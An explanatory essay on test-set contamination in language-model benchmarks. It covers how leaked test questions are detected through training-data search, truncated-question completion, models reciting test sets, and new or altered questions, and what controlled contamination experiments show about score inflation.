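A correct answer is weak evidence of ability if the model saw the same question in training. This problem is called test-set contamination, and it occurs when the training data contains items used to test the model. It can inflate both zero-shot and few-shot scores, and nobody can detect it by reading the prompt. Researchers look for it by searching the training text, getting models to recite test questions, and writing new or altered questions. All these methods can miss leaks or flag leaks that didn't happen, and proving a leak doesn't show how much of a score depends on it.

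### Leaked items, familiar tasks and tuning

One test question in GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs two blue bolts and half as many white ones. The answer is 3. Training could have prepared a model for this question in several ways:

- Under test-set contamination, the training data contains this question, often with its answer.
- Under task contamination, the data contains other school maths problems with their solutions, but not this one.
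- A developer can also tune a model toward GSM8K without using its test questions, for instance by training on imitations of them or on its answer format. Some researchers call this benchmaxxing.

A model can recall the answer to a test question only if the test set contaminated its training data. Practice on other problems may teach it real maths, while tuning toward a benchmark can raise its score there and make it worse at closely related work. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) examined seven pairs of models, each a base model and a version fine-tuned toward SWE-bench, a software engineering test. Fine-tuning cut the share of correct results across three coding benchmarks from 52.4% to 43.1%. One 7-billion-parameter model improved by more than 13% on SWE-bench but fell from 52.9% to 5.8% on a test of writing single methods. Nearly half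 of all the new failures were formatting or parsing errors, so rigid scoring accounts for part of the loss.

### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to search the training data for text from the test. The GPT-2 team did this with 8-grams, which are runs of eight words. In six standard language-modeling test sets, 1% to 6% of the 8-grams also occurred in GPT-2's training data, with an average of 3.2%. The test sets overlapped more with their own official training sets, by 5.9% on average. These are percentages of word sequences, not questions, and many matches were just common phrases.

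Overlap between the test and training data had little effect on GPT-2's scores. Leaving out every LAMBADA passage with any overlap lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. About 15% of the news documents in the CoQA reading test were in the training data, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on these, which added at most a point to its overall score. The CoQA questions themselves couldn't have been in the training data, because CoQA came out after that data was collected.

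GPT-3's training data was about a hundred times larger than GPT-2's. The team tried to remove text that overlapped with the tests before training, but a bug left some of it in, and training the model again would have cost too much. Instead, they flagged every test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, and compared the model's scores on the full test and on the unflagged items. They flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed when the flagged items were excluded.

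A match with the training data can be misleading. The search flagged over 90% of the items in three reading tests, but in every case the team checked, the training data contained the passage without the question and answer. Removing flagged items can also change how hard a test is. In a test of reversed words, many of the flagged items were palindromes such as "kayak", which are trivial to reverse, so removing them lowered the score for a reason unrelated to memory. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, GPT-3 did 3 points worse on the unflagged items, but so did a model 25 times smaller, which had much less capacity to memorise. The team suspected that the flagged items were easier.

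Exact matching also misses leaks. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes using string matching to remove problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, from a training set, and warns that people post reworded versions online that are hard to detect. *IronLLM* (2026) describes searching the pretraining text for 5-grams, giving more weight to rare ones, and searching the fine-tuning data by meaning as well, using vectors that represent what a text is about.

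When a model's training data is public, such searches can find many test questions in it. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) took a run of 25 words from the middle of each sufficiently long problem in MATH-500, a selection from MATH. For 77 of 219 problems, the run also appeared in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model. Only 6.8% of the runs appeared in a large collection of general web text, so most of the exposure probably came from specialised maths data. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they have to look for signs of contamination in the models' output.

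### Finishing a truncated question

A model that can finish a test question after seeing only its beginning probably saw the question in training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models the first part of maths problems, with no examples and no chat template. One prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model completed the original question word for word, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1, given the same prompt, made up a different question.

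The table shows how often two base models reproduced the rest of the question exactly:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, shown 60% | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, shown 40% | Llama 3.1 8B, shown 60% | Llama 3.1 8B, shown 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 39.2% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Given the same 40% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math completed 39.2% of the questions and gave the right answer to 41.2%. The second figure can be higher because a continuation counted as correct if its final number matched, even by accident. The difference between the older and newer tests is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's training data, because a model merely good at guessing how maths questions end would have completed some of the newer ones too.

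It is less clear that Qwen2.5-Math recalled the answers, since it could have reproduced a question and then solved it. But Wu and colleagues found that its responses often included complete reasoning and even code, which suggests that its training data may have contained solutions as well as questions.

Training on test questions is relevant to the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds to a base model. Earlier research had found that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math at random raised its MATH-500 score. Wu and colleagues reproduced this result, but random rewards did not help Llama. On newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen improved steadily only when rewards depended on whether its answers were right. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had led Qwen to retrieve memorised answers.

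Contamination is a plausible explanation, but the experiment changed other things too. The new problems were long sums, unlike the varied questions in MATH-500, and the rewards depended on how close the answer was to the right number rather than whether it was exactly right. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also disappears if the baseline is Qwen's score without a chat template, similar to the template effects described earlier.

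### When the ending is easy to guess

Anand tested the truncation method on seven models, using MATH-500 and 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. The 2026 problems came out after all seven models, so any match on them must be a false alarm. Anand scored the continuations by exact match and by a looser measure of overlap.

The results depended heavily on how much of the question the model had to complete. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the looser measure flagged 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with at most eight words remaining, but only 5.5% of those with 25 or more. Short endings are often easy to guess. For example, an AIME problem may well end with "Find m+n".

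When given 80% of each AIME problem, the models completed 8.6% of all the problems exactly, and 6.2% of those from 2026. When given 40% or 60%, they completed none exactly, so the figures in the table above remain valid. Wu and colleagues' figure of 65.8%, for prompts that contained 80% of each MATH-500 question, probably overstates memorisation.

The method can also miss contamination. DeepSeek made one of its small reasoning models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math 7B. When shown 60% of the text of each MATH-500 question, the original model completed 54.6% of the questions exactly, while the fine-tuned model completed only 2.6%. Anand suggests that later training can remove a model's ability to recite a question while leaving the benefit of having seen it, though the experiment doesn't prove this. A model's failure to complete the questions is weak evidence that it never saw them.

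Comparing models from different families is a useful safeguard, because if they can all finish a question, its ending is probably predictable. Anand counted a problem only if one model came close to the original ending and models from other families mostly didn't. When models were given the first 60% of each problem, 11.4% of MATH-500 counted for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and at most 1.6% for each model outside the Qwen2.5 Instruct family.

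### Writing out the rest of the test

After answering a question in a few-shot prompt, a base model often writes another question in the same format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses this behavior to test whether benchmark questions leaked into the training data. The researchers gave four base models three to eight solved examples and a test question, let the models continue past the answer, and compared the additional text with the rest of the test set. Copying from the prompt couldn't explain a match, because the prompt didn't contain those other test questions.

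An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, any accompanying options or passage, and the reference answer. Differences in capitalization and spacing didn't matter, but a paraphrase didn't count. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, not any program that worked.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval. In one response it answered the question and then produced the next four problems in order, including the misspelling "examble" from the original. This is strong evidence that the model trained on the test.

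The researchers then recalculated each model's scores on 20 benchmarks with no credit for leaked items:

| Base model | HumanEval items written out | Average score | Average with no credit for leaked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

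ERNIE fell from first place to last. The DeepSeek and Tencent models lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points, so a base model can score well without much help from leaks that this method detects.

Even those small losses overstate the leakage. WinoGrande, one of the 20 benchmarks, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, such as whether a surgeon gets the "easier" or the "harder" cases. A model that sees one sentence can work out the other. All four models "wrote out" between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, and the researchers warn that these matches aren't evidence of leakage. But they still deducted the matches from the models' scores, and WinoGrande alone accounts for about a third of the points that the DeepSeek and Tencent models lost.

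In other cases the strict rule misses leaks. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but often a different reference solution. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, yet only 6.1% of the items counted as leaked. If reproducing the question is enough to count an item as leaked, ERNIE's average falls further, to 60.93. Neither rule can detect an item that the model saw but didn't reproduce.

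The same paper reports signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, had seen leaked tests. On nine of 63 computer tasks, the model stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor did so on one. In one task, which asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test would check. These statements are weaker evidence than a copied program, because harmony textbooks also give vocal ranges and another language model decided which statements counted.

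### Why zero credit gives a lower bound

A model may not have answered a test question from memory even if it saw the question in training. It might have been able to solve the problem anyway, or it might not have retained the text. Researchers who give no credit for leaked questions are assuming that the model would have got them all wrong without the leaks. If they have found every leak, the adjusted score is the lowest the model could have got without them. If they missed some, its true score could be even lower.

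The bound can be too low to be useful. ERNIE wrote out 158 of the 164 HumanEval items, so its adjusted score could be at most 6 out of 164, or 3.66%. It got all six of the other items right and reached that maximum, so the score doesn't measure how well ERNIE can program.

One alternative is to look only at the items that didn't leak, as the GPT-3 team did. The last column here is calculated from the other figures:

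| Test | Items ERNIE wrote out | Score on all items | Score with no credit for leaked items | Accuracy on the remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86–87% |
| GPQA (hard science) | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% |

On OpenBookQA, ERNIE did almost as well on the remaining questions as on the leaked ones. It may have known most of the answers anyway, since the other three models scored between 88% and 96%, or it may have seen the remaining questions too. On GPQA, ERNIE got about 76% of the leaked questions right but only 50% of the rest, which is roughly what the other three models scored on the whole test. The leak probably helped, though the leaked questions could also have been easier.

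### New questions of the same kind

Writing new questions is the surest way to rule out leaked ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. They also checked that the two sets were equally hard. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

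With five solved examples in the prompt, some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had memorised part of the test. But this relationship explained only about a third of the variation in the drops (r² = 0.36). Tuning on imitations of GSM8K would also make a model do better on GSM8K's problems than on new ones.

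The results also show that contaminated models can still solve problems they haven't seen. Microsoft's small Phi-2 model scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a clear drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral removed the test questions from the training data of its largest model only. They think it more likely that this model had learned to solve such problems whether or not it had seen them before.

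Hand-written questions are expensive, and once published they too can end up in training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) instead uses a program to create the questions when someone runs the test. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) cites *GSM-Symbolic*'s argument that models' apparent mathematical reasoning may come from matching patterns in the training data, or even from memorising the benchmarks.

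O'Brien and colleagues go further and change the rules of arithmetic, so that a memorised result is usually wrong. They take calculations from GSM8K's solutions and might, for example, make "+" mean multiplication, so 123 + 10 becomes 1,230. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters got 81.7% right when the prompt stated the rule and gave no examples, but only 51.3% when it had to infer the rule from 512 examples. Most of its errors in the second case therefore came from failing to work out the rule, rather than from being unable to apply a rule that conflicts with what it had memorised.

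### Altered tasks

Researchers can also change an existing task just enough that a memorised solution no longer works. A benchmark called MaxxBench does this with 89 programming tasks, changing the requirements or the starting code and updating the tests to match. One change is to require file names in lower case. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models:

| Tasks solved | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
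|---|---|---|
| Original version | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Altered version | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop in percentage points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

These drops are larger than those on GSM1k, even though the models are much newer. But both models still solved more than 60% of the altered tasks, so they weren't just reproducing stored solutions. The drops also don't show how much of the original scores depended on leaked material, because an extra requirement gives a model another chance to fail and may make the task harder even for a programmer who has never seen the original. GSM1k controlled for this by checking that people found the old and new questions equally hard. For altered tasks, a model known not to have seen the originals could provide a similar check.

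Tuning a model toward the benchmark could cause the same drops even if no test items leaked. For example, training on thousands of similar programming tasks may teach the model methods that work on the original items but not on the altered versions.

### Adding the leak on purpose

To measure how much leaked test questions change a score, researchers need to compare models that differ only in their exposure to those questions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The models had to write out full solutions.

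With ten or fewer copies of the test set in training, scores stayed near those of models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, they jumped to their ceiling. For the largest model, 100 copies make up about 2% of all its training text, a much larger share than an accidental leak would give a large commercial model. But a single copy was enough to bring almost every model's loss on the test set below its estimated limit with unlimited training on clean text. A leak can therefore make a model much better at predicting the text of a test without raising its score.

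The gains came entirely from recall. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the scores fell to almost zero, the same level as the uncontaminated models. These models were too small to solve competition maths, so they could succeed only by recall. A larger model might learn something useful from the same text.

Random sampling also disrupts recall of long solutions. If a model samples each token of a memorised solution correctly 99% of the time, it reproduces a 100-token solution in full 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Greedy decoding avoids this problem. In the experiment, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little contamination, but cut the scores of models that had seen 1,000 copies by a factor of about 40.

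Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, report a related sign of memorisation. They sampled 50 responses to each GSM8K question from a contaminated version of Llama 2 at a temperature of 0.7. The samples stayed close to the greedy response on leaked questions and varied more on others. Similar samples alone can't identify a leak, because a model can also respond consistently when it has learned the material well or has learned a consistent error.

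Hou and colleagues also explain that average scores are a poor check on attempts to suppress memorised answers, because errors on different questions can cancel out. If an attempt leaves a model's chance of success 30 percentage points too high on half the questions and pushes it 30 points too low on the other half, the average matches an uncontaminated model's, even though the model's chance of success is wrong on every question.

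The effect of seeing a test question can also fade as training continues, so when and how often the question appeared can matter as much as whether it appeared. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that with enough further training, even 12 repetitions of a test question can stop making a noticeable difference to accuracy. When a model with 124 million parameters saw the questions partway through training, much of the effect on its loss was gone after 2.5 billion more tokens of other text.

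### What LeakScale adds

These training experiments compare different models or different questions. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, compares answers to the same question from two versions of one model, only one of which has seen the answer. Singh created 2,048 programming tasks, each missing one value, such as a threshold, to be chosen from four options. The right value was picked arbitrarily, so a model could know it only by having seen it in training, paired with the task's unique code.

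Singh divided the tasks in half and trained two add-ons to the same model, one on the answers to each half. Every task was therefore familiar to one version and new to the other, which rules out the possibility that the leaked tasks were just easier. The prompts contained no solved examples. The last two columns of the table give the difference when Singh reworded the task, and when Singh renamed the parts of its data:

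| Model and type of task | Accuracy, not exposed | Accuracy, exposed | Difference in points | Reworded | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

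All the differences are statistically significant, and in this design only exposure can explain them, but they are surprisingly small. Each answer appeared 64 times in training, yet a model recalled only 4–14% of them, assuming it guessed among the four values whenever it didn't recall the answer. A model can therefore see an answer many times and still fail to use it. The size of the effect partly reflects Singh's settings, which included scaling down the add-ons and, in one case, sampling at a temperature of 1.8.

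We can't use this result to work out how many points to subtract from a real benchmark score. Singh added the leak during fine-tuning, rather than among trillions of tokens of web text, and chose questions that no amount of skill could answer. On an ordinary maths test, a capable model would solve many of the leaked problems anyway, so the leak could not raise its score as much.

Singh's results on reworded tasks seem to conflict with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose models failed completely when the wording changed. The results probably differ because the models had memorised different things. Schaeffer's small models had learned long strings of text, which rewording interrupts. Singh's had learned to connect a code with a value, and the code stayed the same in every version of the task. A large drop on reworded questions can therefore be a sign of memorisation, but a model that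 does equally well on them may still be relying on an answer it saw in training.
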